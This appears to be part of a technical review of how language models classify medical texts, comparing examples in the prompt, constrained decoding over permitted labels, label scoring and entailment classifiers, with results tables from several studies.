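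Examples can also help newer models choose better among the permitted labels. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models to mark certain verb phrases with a 1 and everything else with a 0. Without examples, the models tended to answer 0 every time, which is always valid but often wrong. Examples of both labels largely removed this bias and brought two of the models to about 85% accuracy. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, then gave too many 1s.

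*In-Context Fixation* (2026) finds that when all the demonstrations have the same label, that label can override the meaning of the test text. It proposes ending the prompt with one correctly labelled example from a different class. This remedy matches the preference for later examples that Kossen and colleagues found, and it would be easy to add to a system that retrieves similar texts.

The strongest recent evidence against relying on demonstrations comes from a study of multiple-choice questions. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) told 20 instruction-tuned models which symbols they could answer with, and accepted only exact matches. Adding three examples to the prompt raised the average share of valid answers from 64.7% to 71.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

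| Symbols for the options | Valid answers, no examples | Valid answers, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Letters (A, B, C …) | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Numbers (1, 2, 3 …) | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Roman numerals (I, II, III …) | 44.1% | 56.1% |

The average covers large differences between models. Examples raised the share of valid letter answers from 16% to 71% for one 70-billion-weight Llama model, but lowered it from 85% to 74% for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Many of the invalid answers were numbers, although the prompt had asked for letters or Roman numerals. If the number gives the option's position, this is a format error, because "2" then means the same as "B".

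The choice of symbols made far more difference than the examples did. A simple experiment for medical classification would therefore be to number the categories in the prompt and ask for the number. The Medical Abstracts corpus originally had numbers for its five classes, so a program could match the answers without any names. Lim and Lim found that numbers gave the highest accuracy and the most valid answers, but a medical test would have to check both. No parser can detect the error if a model writes "3" for category 2, whereas a misspelled disease name still shows which category was intended.

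## Restricting the decoder to the permitted labels

Examples, label lists and numbered options make an invalid answer less probable, but the model can still produce one. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that could not lead to a permitted label. It does not improve the model's ability to interpret the text, so the label can still be wrong. Blocking tokens also sometimes changes which label the model produces.

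### From a list of labels to a tree of tokens

The program first splits each permitted label into tokens and stores the labels in a prefix tree, or trie. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) describes generation as a walk through this tree from the root, where the answer starts, to a leaf, where a label is complete. Labels that begin with the same tokens share a path until they differ. The walk repeats four steps:

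1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as usual.
2. The program sets the probability of every token that does not continue a path in the tree to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It picks a token, moves one step down the tree and returns to step 1, until it reaches an end marker.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write steps 2 and 3 as a formula. If s is the next token, x the prompt and p the part of the answer already written, then:

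P_C(s | x, p) = P(s | x, p) / Z if s is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens at that step. If Z is 1, the constraint changes nothing. If Z is 0.1, it removes 90% of the probability, and each permitted token becomes ten times as probable.

Restricting the decoder redistributes the blocked words' probability without regard to meaning. In an earlier example, a model gave each of the five Medical Abstracts labels a probability of 0.12 and the word "cancer" 0.40. If each label is certain once its first token is written, blocking "cancer" raises all five labels to 0.20. "Neoplasms" gains no more than "nervous system diseases", although it means nearly the same as "cancer".

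These five labels all begin with different words, so the first step usually determines the label. After "digestive", the tree permits only "system", then only "diseases", then the end marker. In other label sets, the choice comes later. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) gives the example of "very positive" and "very negative", which share their first token but have opposite meanings.

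Tokens don't always line up with the spelling of the labels. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) illustrates this with a tree built from letters, in which the single token "medic" covers five steps. The program must then work out which tokens fit at each point in the tree. Building the tree from tokens avoids this, but a tree that stores only one way of splitting each label into tokens blocks every other way of splitting it.

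### JSON in the prompt and schemas with listed values

Many users ask in the prompt for an answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read easily, but the model may ignore the request. Some software blocks any token that would break the rules of JSON. The model can still produce a label that isn't permitted, because `{"label": "cardiomyopathy"}` is valid JSON whether or not "cardiomyopathy" is on the list of labels.

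To restrict the label as well, the user supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted output, that lists the permitted values for the field as an enum. Software such as Outlines converts the schema into a finite-state machine, which defines the tokens allowed at each point, and uses it in the same way as the tree.

| Method | Prose instead of JSON | A label outside the list | A permitted but wrong label |
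|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for JSON | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The decoder enforces JSON, with any text as the label | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| The decoder enforces JSON with listed values | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |

Nguyen and colleagues call the second method a format constraint and the restriction that the third adds a validity constraint. "Structured output" in a paper may refer to any of the three methods, but only the third prevents hallucinated labels.

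A schema can also be used to check the model's output after generation. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, did this with hospital discharge summaries and excluded the records that failed. This guarantees that every remaining label is permitted, but it loses records that constrained decoding would keep.

### How the guarantee can change the choice

In an invented example, an abstract describes patients with persistent fever and fatigue, a few of whom also have weakened heart muscle. The correct label is "general pathological conditions". For the first token, the model gives "cardi" a probability of 0.6 and "general" 0.4. After "cardi", it gives 0.9 to the rest of "cardiomyopathy", a disease of the heart muscle, and 0.1 to the rest of "cardiovascular diseases". After "general", it gives 0.9 to "pathological conditions".

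The whole label "cardiovascular diseases" therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and "general pathological conditions" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is six times as high. Greedy constrained decoding still returns the cardiovascular label. It picks "cardi" because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then it has to follow the only branch that continues from there, because it doesn't go back to reconsider earlier choices.

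*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) identifies this as the method's basic weakness. The program commits to the beginning of an answer even when its most probable endings are errors, which can make improbable answers much more likely. The table shows how often each procedure would return each answer in the example.

| Procedure | Cardiovascular diseases | General pathological conditions | Invalid |
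|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no constraint | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Sampling, with the constraint | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Sampling again until the answer is valid | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Greedy, no constraint | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Greedy, with the constraint | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Resampling until the answer is valid keeps the original one-to-six ratio between the two labels. It takes about 2.4 attempts per abstract here, since 42% of answers are valid, and many more when valid answers are rare. The program could instead compare the probabilities of the complete labels, which would give the general label every time.

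However, the more probable label is not always the right one. Cardiomyopathy is a cardiovascular disease, so if the abstract had mainly been about heart muscle, the greedy constrained answer would have been correct and the more probable label wrong. The model would then have identified the topic correctly but given it the wrong name, which the constraint would have corrected.

This works only when the blocked answer and the permitted label share a meaning as well as their first letters. Suppose another abstract is about infections in newborn babies, and the model generates "neo" as the start of "neonatal sepsis". If the only permitted label with that beginning is "neoplasms", the constrained program would label the abstract as being about tumours. Without the constraint, a parser would have rejected "neonatal sepsis", and a person or a later mapping step could have dealt with it.

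With greedy decoding, restricting the decoder to the permitted labels does not change an answer that was already exactly one of them. Each token in that answer had the highest probability in the whole vocabulary, so it also has the highest probability among the permitted tokens. This assumes that the prompt is the same and that the tree of permitted labels contains the same token sequence the model generated.

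Nguyen and colleagues prove a related result for sampling. If Y is the correct answer and the constraint permits it, then:

P_C(Y | x) = P(Y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y | x)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability of a permitted label, whether it is right or wrong. In the example, the probability of the correct label rises from 0.36 to 0.36/0.9 = 0.40, and the probability of the cardiovascular label, which is wrong, rises from 0.06 to 0.06/0.1 = 0.60. Sampling with the constraint therefore produces slightly more correct answers and ten times as many that are permitted but wrong.

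### Fourteen medical datasets without an unconstrained comparison

Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*, used constrained decoding on 14 medical classification datasets with at most ten labels each. One is LitCovid, where GPT-4 had invented the topic "Telemedicine". Others involve distinguishing doctors from patients in a dialogue, finding drug side effects in patients' comments, and identifying diseases in tweets in three languages. They randomly sampled 500 texts from each of the larger datasets and gave the models no examples.

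They tested BioMistral 7B, which was further trained on biomedical text, and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Besides the standard prompt, they tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and adding related abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The table shows micro F1 scores, out of 100, averaged over the datasets.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | BioMistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
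|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.9 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| With reasoning | 30.6 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| With reasoning and PubMed abstracts | 14.3 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

These scores are low even though every answer contained a permitted label. Guessing at random from the label set, which also never produces an invalid label, would score about 41.5 on average on the datasets with one label per text and 21.5 on those with several. Nagar and colleagues report that the models did not beat these averages, although they beat guessing on all but two of the datasets.

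The study has no run without the constraint, so it cannot show how much the constraint helped or harmed. Nagar and colleagues mention that hallucinations caused parsing problems in their first experiments, but they give no rate. It is also unclear how strict the constraint was. They describe it as ensuring "at least one label" in the output, which might still have allowed other text, or an invented label next to a permitted one.

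A proper comparison would run the same prompts and texts with and without the constraint, and count how many answers are correct, permitted but wrong, or invalid in each case. Restricting the decoder used to require access to the model's token probabilities, which is one reason Nagar and colleagues used only open models. Some companies now enforce schemas on their own servers, so several closed models could be tested the same way.

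### Studies of constraints and accuracy

Cook and Song compared constrained and unconstrained decoding outside medicine. They tested 11 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without examples, on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Excluding the two small Llama models, average accuracy was 72.4% without the constraint and 72.3% with greedy constrained decoding. These models rarely gave an invalid answer, so the constraint had little to correct. Across several ways of asking for the label, the rate of invalid answers was 0.22% for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 0.01% for the largest.

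The effects are larger in small models than on average. The next table gives the share of texts for which the constraint turned a wrong or unreadable answer into a correct one, and the share for which it did the reverse.

| Model | Dataset | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Banking77 (77 labels) | 1.66% | 11.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLINC150 (151 labels) | 3.00% | 6.07% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CLINC150 | 2.56% | 1.82% |
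| Gemma 4 E2B | CLINC150 | 0.31% | 2.78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | CLINC150 | 0.04% | 0.00% |

Both datasets contain customers' requests, which the model sorts by purpose. The parser probably explains why the constraint spoiled answers, despite the rule that greedy constrained decoding leaves a valid answer unchanged. Without the constraint, Cook and Song searched the output for a label, so an answer could count as correct even if the model put "Answer:" or a bullet point before it. With the constraint, the model can't write "Answer:" and has to start with a label immediately, even if it gives the first token of every label a very low probability. For the smallest Llama model, a lenient parser would have been the better remedy, because the constraint apparently turned many harmless format errors into wrong labels.

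The problem in the invented cardiology example also seems rare, at least for these models. Choosing the most probable complete label gave the same average accuracy as greedy constrained decoding, 72.3%. Replacing the labels with single-token codes, such as letters, would prevent overlaps like "neonatal" and "neoplasms", but it lowered accuracy under the constraint to 66.7%. Numbering medical categories to reduce format errors may therefore lower accuracy too.

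The order of events matters more when the answer requires reasoning. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tam and colleagues (2024) found that models were less accurate when they had to reason inside a JSON structure than when they reasoned freely, and later studies attributed this to the constraint shifting the model's probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues argue that these comparisons changed the prompt as well as the constraint. They tested ten models on arithmetic, competition mathematics and a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of four names.

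In one experiment on the puzzle, six models first reasoned freely. A second model then extracted the answer from that reasoning, both with and without a constraint that allowed only four-letter answers. The constraint raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The study's largest gain from such validity constraints was 17.4%. A five-letter answer to the puzzle is like a hallucinated label because it cannot be correct, although these are not classification tasks.

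*The Format Tax* (2026) also separates the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free-form answers. It fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a particular format, and only 55.7% of the answers followed that format. Enforcing the format with a grammar raised that share to 92.2%, but accuracy fell slightly further, to 55.7%. Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for the format.

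*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs but Reveals a Scale-Dependent Semantic Gap* (2026) reports a similar test with five small models and 14 tasks. It scores the structure and content of each answer separately, which would suit medical classification well.

Together, these studies suggest that blocking tokens rarely makes a capable model less accurate, provided the correct label is on the list and the model can do any reasoning first. They are much less reassuring about small models, which a hospital may prefer because it can run them on its own computers. None of the comparisons used clinical notes.

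### Listing every category before choosing one

The order of the fields in a schema can also change the answer, even when the permitted labels stay the same. Choo and Hong (2026), in *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, studied 1,441 comments from users of a clinical decision support system, which gives staff alerts and advice, in 166 South Korean hospitals. The models sorted the comments into seven domains, including technology and organization.

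In the standard format, the model first named the main domain and then an associated one, or "NONE". Choo and Hong suspected that models chose "NONE" too readily after naming a main domain. In their alternative, Enum-First, the model listed every relevant domain before it picked the main one. A second entry, if there was one, became the associated domain. The table gives the share of comments that received only one domain.

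| Format | Magistral Small | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 54.1% |
| Standard, with extra instructions | 79.8% | 22.6% |
| Enum-First | 39.9% | 0.6% |
| Enum-First, with extra instructions | 19.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figures, a fall from 96% to 19% for Magistral and from 54% to 0% for Qwen3, measure the combined effect of the new format and extra instructions. The extra instructions were to look for words like "because" and "but", check all seven domains, and use "NONE" rarely. The Enum-First prompt also instructed the models to include a domain with a relevance of only 2 out of 10. The order of the fields probably contributed a lot to the fall, but the extra instructions may also have contributed.

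Every condition used constrained JSON decoding at a temperature of zero, so the experiment compares two constrained formats and does not measure the effect of adding a constraint.

Choo and Hong did not measure accuracy either, because they were studying how many labels the models gave. They compared the labels with human judgement only in a preliminary check of 150 comments, in which annotators found a single domain in 16.7% to 41.3%. Magistral's two Enum-First rates fall within this range, but it may have given a single domain to different comments than the annotators did. Qwen3 clearly assigned too many domains in the new format. Even if only 16.7% of all the comments concern a single domain, Qwen3 added a needless second one to about 240 of them. One comment that consisted only of "XAI", short for explainable AI, received two domains.

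Enum-First might help with the Hallmarks of Cancer corpus, where an abstract can have several labels and a model might stop after the first. But it would have to allow an empty list, because some abstracts have no hallmark, whereas the Enum-First prompt specified one to four domains.

### Device reports with 1,154 labels

*MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark with a far larger label set, made up of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that failed or harmed patients. The 1,154 labels form a three-level hierarchy, so a report with the code A040507 must also have the broader codes A0405 and A04. The average report has almost nine labels.

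The paper says that performance on such tasks is sensitive to output constraints, but does not test this experimentally. The prompted models received the label list, ten similar reports with their labels, and repeated instructions not to invent labels. They could also return an empty list. The paper describes nothing that would have blocked other codes, and does not report how often the models returned invalid ones.

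The prompted models' macro F1 ranged from 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.54 for GPT-5. Kimi K2, a very large open model, scored only 0.09. Without a count of invalid outputs, readers cannot tell whether Kimi K2 invented codes, wrote them in the wrong form or chose the wrong ones. Rerunning it with decoding restricted to the permitted codes would help separate these cases.

The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 0.54 with a classification layer, which can only output the 1,154 labels, and 0.50 when it wrote the codes as text. Invalid codes may account for some of the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Agarwal and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each label in the first version and limited the second to 50 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer lists.

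After each label, a decoder for this task would need to let the model either return to the start of the tree or output the end marker. It could also block codes that are already on the list. The tree would not ensure that A040507 comes with its two broader codes, but a short script can add those afterwards without changing the meaning of the model's answer.

### When no label fits

A constrained model has to choose a label from the list, even when none fits. It would have to put an article about telemedicine under one of LitCovid's seven topics, and classify the harmless sentence about Tennessee that a model had labelled "None" as some kind of election manipulation. The hallucinated labels in these cases were useful because they showed a gap in the list, and the constraint removes them.

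Dividing by Z also makes an unlikely label look likely. Suppose an abstract is about hospital staffing, and the first tokens of the five Medical Abstracts labels have a total probability, Z, of only 0.02, with 0.012 on "general". After the division, "general" has a probability of 0.60. A program can record Z and send texts with very low values to a person. This would catch the staffing abstract and also the abstract on fever and fatigue, where Z falls to 0.1 after "cardi". A low Z can also mean that the model was about to write "Answer:", so the threshold would need testing.

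The more common solution is to add "other" or "none of these" to the list. This works only if the model uses that label when it should. *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models* (Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 4,553 medical terms from the records of people who had come to emergency departments with mental health problems. Without being given examples, the model sorted 846 mental health terms into 42 categories and 3,707 physical health terms into 19. Two clinicians had agreed on the correct categories.

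GPT-4 Turbo correctly labeled only 29% of the 156 terms that belonged under "miscellaneous psychiatric symptoms" and 47% of the 559 that belonged under "other physical symptoms and conditions". It spread the remaining 111 psychiatric terms over 28 more specific categories. The published recall and F1 scores imply that it used the psychiatric catch-all about 75 times, half as often as the clinicians, and the physical one about 400 times. About 60% of its assignments to these two categories were correct.

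"Miscellaneous" is difficult partly because a model has to rule out the other 41 categories to use it correctly, and clinicians may decide what belongs in those categories in ways that the names do not reveal. A short definition of each category might help. Cardamone and colleagues sorted single terms rather than whole notes, so the result may not apply to longer texts.

Other models often choose catch-all categories. Murin asked two OpenAI models from March 2026 to choose the main reason for admission from 47 tags. The smaller one, GPT-5.4 nano, chose catch-all categories for 44% of its answers, and the full GPT-5.4 did so for 26%. Murin had no correct answers to compare them with, so either figure could be too high or too low. But a hospital that switched from one model to the other would see its number of "other" cases change sharply even if its patients stayed the same.

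An "other" label also does not show why no other label fit. The list may lack the right category, or the note may not contain enough information to decide. Murin's schema included a "not documented" option in 17 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had a cognitive impairment. The model was supposed to answer "no" if the note ruled the finding out and "not documented" if the note did not mention it. The models often gave different answers when the prompt was worded in three different ways. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so the models were fairly consistent about which findings were present but much less consistent about whether a note ruled a finding out or did not mention it.

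A schema for a fixed list of diseases could offer both "none of these" and "not enough information", followed by a free-text field for the category the model would otherwise have output. The label field would then contain only permitted values, making it suitable for a database, and "telemedicine" would appear in the free-text field, where someone revising the list could find it.

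## Scoring the labels instead of reading a written answer

With constrained decoding, the model still writes its answer one token at a time. Label scoring instead compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted labels and picks the label with the highest, so there is no written answer to parse and no output can be invalid. The scores also show how strongly the model favours a label, which helps a person decide what to check first. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) compared label scoring with written answers on a task where the models almost never gave an invalid answer but often gave a wrong one.

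### Abstracts from 15 drug reviews

A systematic review collects every study that meets a fixed set of criteria. For each of 15 reviews of drug groups, such as statins and beta blockers, an expert read the abstracts (16,483 in total) and decided which articles to keep for a full reading. The share kept ranged from 2.2% for muscle relaxants to 34.5% for triptans (migraine drugs) and averaged about 19% per review.

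Proboszcz and Cichosz gave the abstracts to four open instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They tried six prompts without examples, all requiring a "yes" or "no" answer. In some they asked whether the text was an abstract of a high-quality article on the topic, and in others whether the review should include the article. None of the prompts gave the review's actual criteria. The expert had rejected articles for reasons such as the wrong patients or the wrong study design, so the models had to guess part of what the labels meant, even though the labels were very easy to write.

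The program stopped each answer as soon as it found "yes" or "no". For every combination of review and prompt, at most 0.03% of answers contained neither word. One of these answers said that an abstract seemed relevant to beta blockers but did not mention them. It included a request for the full article and ended with "I'd say: Maybe." That is a reasonable opinion but a hallucinated label, because the label set contains only "yes" and "no".

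### What a default class does

The program turned every unrecognised answer into "no", the larger class in all 15 reviews. This rule removes all invalid outputs, and it is usually right simply because most abstracts are in that class.

At a rate of 0.03%, the rule cannot have affected the results. It would matter more with a model that followed the answer format less reliably. In the opioid review, the expert kept about 43 of 1,772 abstracts. If 5% of a model's answers were unreadable and these were spread evenly, the rule would label 89 abstracts "no", 87 of them correctly. The model would get credit for 87 decisions it never made, and the review would lose two relevant articles without anyone noticing. The loss would be greater if models wrote "maybe" mostly for borderline abstracts, which seems likely. For this kind of screening, "yes" would be a safer default, since someone reads the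 full article afterwards and can still reject it.

### Valid answers and a low correlation

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that always answered "no" would be right about 81% of the time on average. Proboszcz and Cichosz therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of all four combinations of answer and truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

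TN stands for true negatives, the abstracts that the model correctly rejects. The coefficient is 1 when every answer is right, 0 when the answers are unrelated to the truth, and −1 when every answer is wrong.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 abstracts belong in a review. A model answers "yes" to 800 of them, including 186 of the 200. It has then wrongly accepted 614, correctly rejected 186 and missed 14:

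MCC = (186 × 186 − 614 × 14) / √(800 × 200 × 800 × 200) = 26,000 / 160,000 ≈ 0.16

These invented numbers are close to the real results. The average MCC was between 0.13 and 0.16, depending on the prompt. The models found 93% to 96% of the relevant abstracts, but only 22% to 23% of the abstracts they accepted were relevant. Mistral 7B said "yes" to almost everything. Constrained decoding or a better parser could hardly have improved these scores, because nearly every answer was already one of the allowed labels.

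### Five ways of reading the output

Proboszcz and Cichosz then took two of the prompts and compared five ways of getting a decision from the model. In three of them, the model wrote one word, a small JSON object with "true" or "false", or a rating of the abstract from 0 to 5. In the other two, the model wrote nothing, and the decision was based only on the probabilities for its first token. One of these used the first token of the one-word answer. The other used the first token of the JSON value, with the opening of the object already supplied so that the next token should be "true" or "false".

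The program adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin each answer, whether or not they are capitalised, and then rescales the two totals so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, "yes" 0.09, "No" 0.15 and "no" 0.03. The remaining 0.28 is on words like "This" and "Based". The score is then:

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)] = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75

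As with constrained decoding, the rescaling hides how little probability the permitted answers may have had, unless the program also records their total.

Proboszcz and Cichosz compared the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. A program sorts the abstracts from the highest score to the lowest and calculates the precision and recall so far at each point in the list. The area is 1 if all the relevant abstracts come first. If the order is random, the area is roughly equal to the share of abstracts that are relevant, which is 0.19 on average here. The MCC column is the average for the two prompts, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

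| What the program reads | Area under the precision-recall curve | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Written word | 0.228 | 0.16 |
| Written JSON | 0.236 | 0.18 |
| Written rating from 0 to 5 | 0.257 | 0.13 |
| First-token probabilities, word | 0.362 | 0.17 |
| First-token probabilities, JSON | 0.346 | 0.18 |

First-token probabilities ranked the abstracts much better but hardly improved the decisions about which to accept. The MCC barely changed because the program accepted every abstract that scored above 0.5, and most of the models' scores did. Some of the gain in the area under the curve is automatic, since a written "yes" or "no" provides only two scores and leaves hundreds of abstracts tied. The finer scores are still useful to a reviewer, who can start at the top of the list or raise the cut-off to reject more abstracts. However, someone must label some abstracts to choose a good cut-off.

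The answer a model scores highest by its first token is not always the one it would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that they often differed in instruction-tuned models, especially where a model might refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token scores to changes in the question, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

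In the drug reviews, label scoring and written answers usually agreed when the answer was one word, but not always when it was JSON. With one prompt, Mistral 7B accepted 79% of the relevant abstracts when it wrote the whole JSON object, but only 41% when the program supplied the opening of the object and read the next token. Invalid outputs had little effect on either figure, so anyone who switches to label scoring should measure accuracy again.

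### Similar examples and trained classifiers

Adding examples to the prompt improved the order further when they were the labelled abstracts most similar to the one being classified. With the first-token method and one-word answers, the area rose from 0.363 without examples to 0.428 with one and 0.468 with three. Another way of finding similar abstracts raised it to 0.476. Three random examples gave 0.357, no better than using none.

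This fits the earlier findings that random examples mainly keep answers valid and that similar ones also help a model choose the right label. The answers here were already valid. The similar examples did not make the models more selective, though. The average MCC was 0.16 with three similar examples and 0.17 without any.

Finding similar examples also requires a large labelled collection. Over a whole test, the program used about 80% of the available training abstracts at least once. Someone with that many labels could train a conventional classifier instead, and the next table shows that several of these did better. The language models in the table were all given three similar examples.

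| Classifier | Area under the precision-recall curve | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tuned | 0.556 | 0.35 |
| SciDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.531 | 0.40 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.499 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.495 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.439 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.335 | 0.22 |

Naive Bayes and random forests are old methods that work from word counts and need very little computing power. SciDeBERTa is a BERT-style model trained on scientific text.

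The low area under the curve for GPT-4.1 mini is surprising, because mini is larger than nano and made better yes-or-no decisions than Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and the program set all others to zero. If mini put nearly all its probability on one word, many abstracts would have had almost the same score, which would explain why it ranked them poorly. Proboszcz and Cichosz chose GPT-4.1 because it was the latest OpenAI series that provided token probabilities. More capable models would probably make better decisions, but label scoring may not be possible with them.

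### Entailment classifiers

Another way to score labels uses a model that does not generate text. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) proposed treating classification as textual entailment, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. The text to classify is the premise, and a program turns each label into a hypothesis, such as "This abstract is about neoplasms". A trained model scores how well the premise supports each hypothesis, and the label with the highest score is chosen.

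Such a classifier cannot produce a label outside the given set because it only scores the hypotheses it receives. Unlike a conventional classifier, it needs no training on new categories, since their names are part of the input. It can also accept every hypothesis that the text supports, which would suit abstracts with several labels or none. However, many users take only the highest-scoring hypothesis, so every text gets a label even if none fits.

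Entailment classifiers are no longer the most accurate zero-shot method. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested 38 models on 22 English datasets, none of them medical. The best entailment classifier averaged a macro F1 of 0.60. An instruction-tuned Mistral model with 12 billion parameters reached 0.67 when a program compared its next-token probabilities for the listed options. The best result, 0.72, came from a reranker, a model designed to sort search results by relevance. None of these methods can return a label outside the list, so their scores differ only because they chose different permitted labels. However, the entailment models are much smaller, typically about 300 million parameters, so a hospital could run one on an ordinary computer.

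### Drug and non-drug trials in rheumatology

In *Performance of Zero-Shot Classifiers for Categorizing RCT Abstracts by Intervention Type*, Buitrago-Garcia, Courvoisier and colleagues (2026) used two entailment classifiers to sort 1,054 abstracts of rheumatology trials. One was based on DeBERTa and the other on BART, both earlier-generation language models. Of the trials, 452 tested a drug and 602 tested something else, such as exercise or surgery. The table shows how the classifiers' accuracy changed with the wording of the two labels.

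| Labels | DeBERTa | BART |
|---|---|---|
| drug / non-drug | 88.1% | 84.9% |
| drug intervention / non-drug intervention | 82.5% | 86.9% |
| pharmacological treatment / non-pharmacological treatment | 84.3% | 86.3% |
| pharmacological treatment / other | 78.4% | 86.1% |
| drug intervention / other | 70.3% | 85.4% |

DeBERTa did worst when the second label was "other". The published figures imply that with the labels "drug intervention" and "other", it put about 760 abstracts in the drug class, over 300 too many. An entailment model scores each label's hypothesis separately, but "other" has meaning only in relation to the first label, so DeBERTa may have had little to match against the text. BART did much better, so the problem does not affect every entailment model.

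Llama 3 8B saw examples and reasoned step by step before writing its answers, which were right 85.5% to 90.8% of the time, depending on the prompt. Between 0.3% and 5.1% of its answers were badly formatted or named a category not on the list. Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues counted all of these as wrong rather than assigning them to a default class.

That choice explains most of the difference in accuracy between two of the prompts. Both asked the model to choose between two categories, but only one gave context for the task. Without the context, 5.1% of the answers were invalid and accuracy was 85.5%. With it, 0.3% were invalid and accuracy was 89.3%. Dividing accuracy by the share of valid answers gives about 90% in both cases, so the context seems to have reduced invalid answers without making the valid ones more accurate. If the trials with invalid answers had the same mix of categories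 as the rest, labeling them "non-drug" by default would have raised the lower score to about 88% without any change to the model.

A reviewer with no experience in this work was right 85.9% of the time, slightly less often than the best version of each model. The comparison probably favours the reviewer, because two specialists produced the reference labels by checking and correcting that reviewer's own labels.

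The entailment classifiers did badly when choosing among 11 detailed kinds of non-drug treatment, although every wrong answer was still one of the 11 labels. Accuracy was as high as 92.6% for surgery but zero or close to it for medical devices and wellness treatments.

### The "general pathological conditions" category

One vague category caused most of the difficulty on the Medical Abstracts corpus. In 2022, Schopf and colleagues gave three entailment classifiers only the names of the corpus's five classes. The DeBERTa model classified 57.3% of the abstracts correctly and the BART model 56.9%, the two best results among the 13 methods they compared. The third classifier, which used the smaller DistilBERT model, classified only 25.7% correctly.

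Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues used a larger DeBERTa model and replaced each name with five detailed hypotheses. One of those for neoplasms, for example, lists tumours, carcinomas, lymphomas and metastatic disease. For each category c, they averaged the five entailment probabilities and then applied a softmax to the averages:

p̄(c) = [p₁(c) + p₂(c) + … + p₅(c)] / 5

s(c) = exp(p̄(c)) / Σ exp(p̄(c′)), summed over all five categories c′

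The method chooses the category with the highest s(c). This score cannot be read as the probability that the category is correct, although the paper calls it a confidence. Even if the model gave one category a probability of 1 and the other four a probability of 0, the highest s(c) would be e / (e + 4), or about 0.40. A program that sent every abstract scoring below 0.50 to a person would therefore send all of them.

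The researchers tested 1,000 abstracts from each category.

| Category | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Neoplasms | 85.7% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 84.2% |
| Digestive system diseases | 76.7% |
| Nervous system diseases | 74.5% |
| General pathological conditions | 6.0% |

The macro F1 was 0.60. Using equal numbers of abstracts per category makes the overall result look better than it would in the full corpus, where a third of the abstracts belong to the general category. Weighting the five rates by the real class sizes gives an accuracy of about 56%, almost the same as in 2022. The larger model and the 25 detailed hypotheses therefore seem to have improved the overall result little.

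Of the 1,000 general abstracts, the model labelled 326 as neoplasms. To find out why such errors happened, Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues examined five misclassified abstracts with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a decision. The model labelled an abstract on the safety of outpatient lung biopsies as neoplasms because of the word "biopsy". It labelled one on bleeding in patients with kidney failure as cardiovascular diseases, mainly because of "pressure" and "blood". For an abstract on a streptococcal throat infection, also labelled as neoplasms, the most influential words were "it" and "diagnose", which suggests that the model found no informative words.

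The model may have been right in another of the five cases. The abstract describes how cells infected with a papillomavirus become malignant, so "neoplasms" is a sensible label, although the corpus puts the abstract under general conditions. The paper calls the model's label correct in one place and an error in another.

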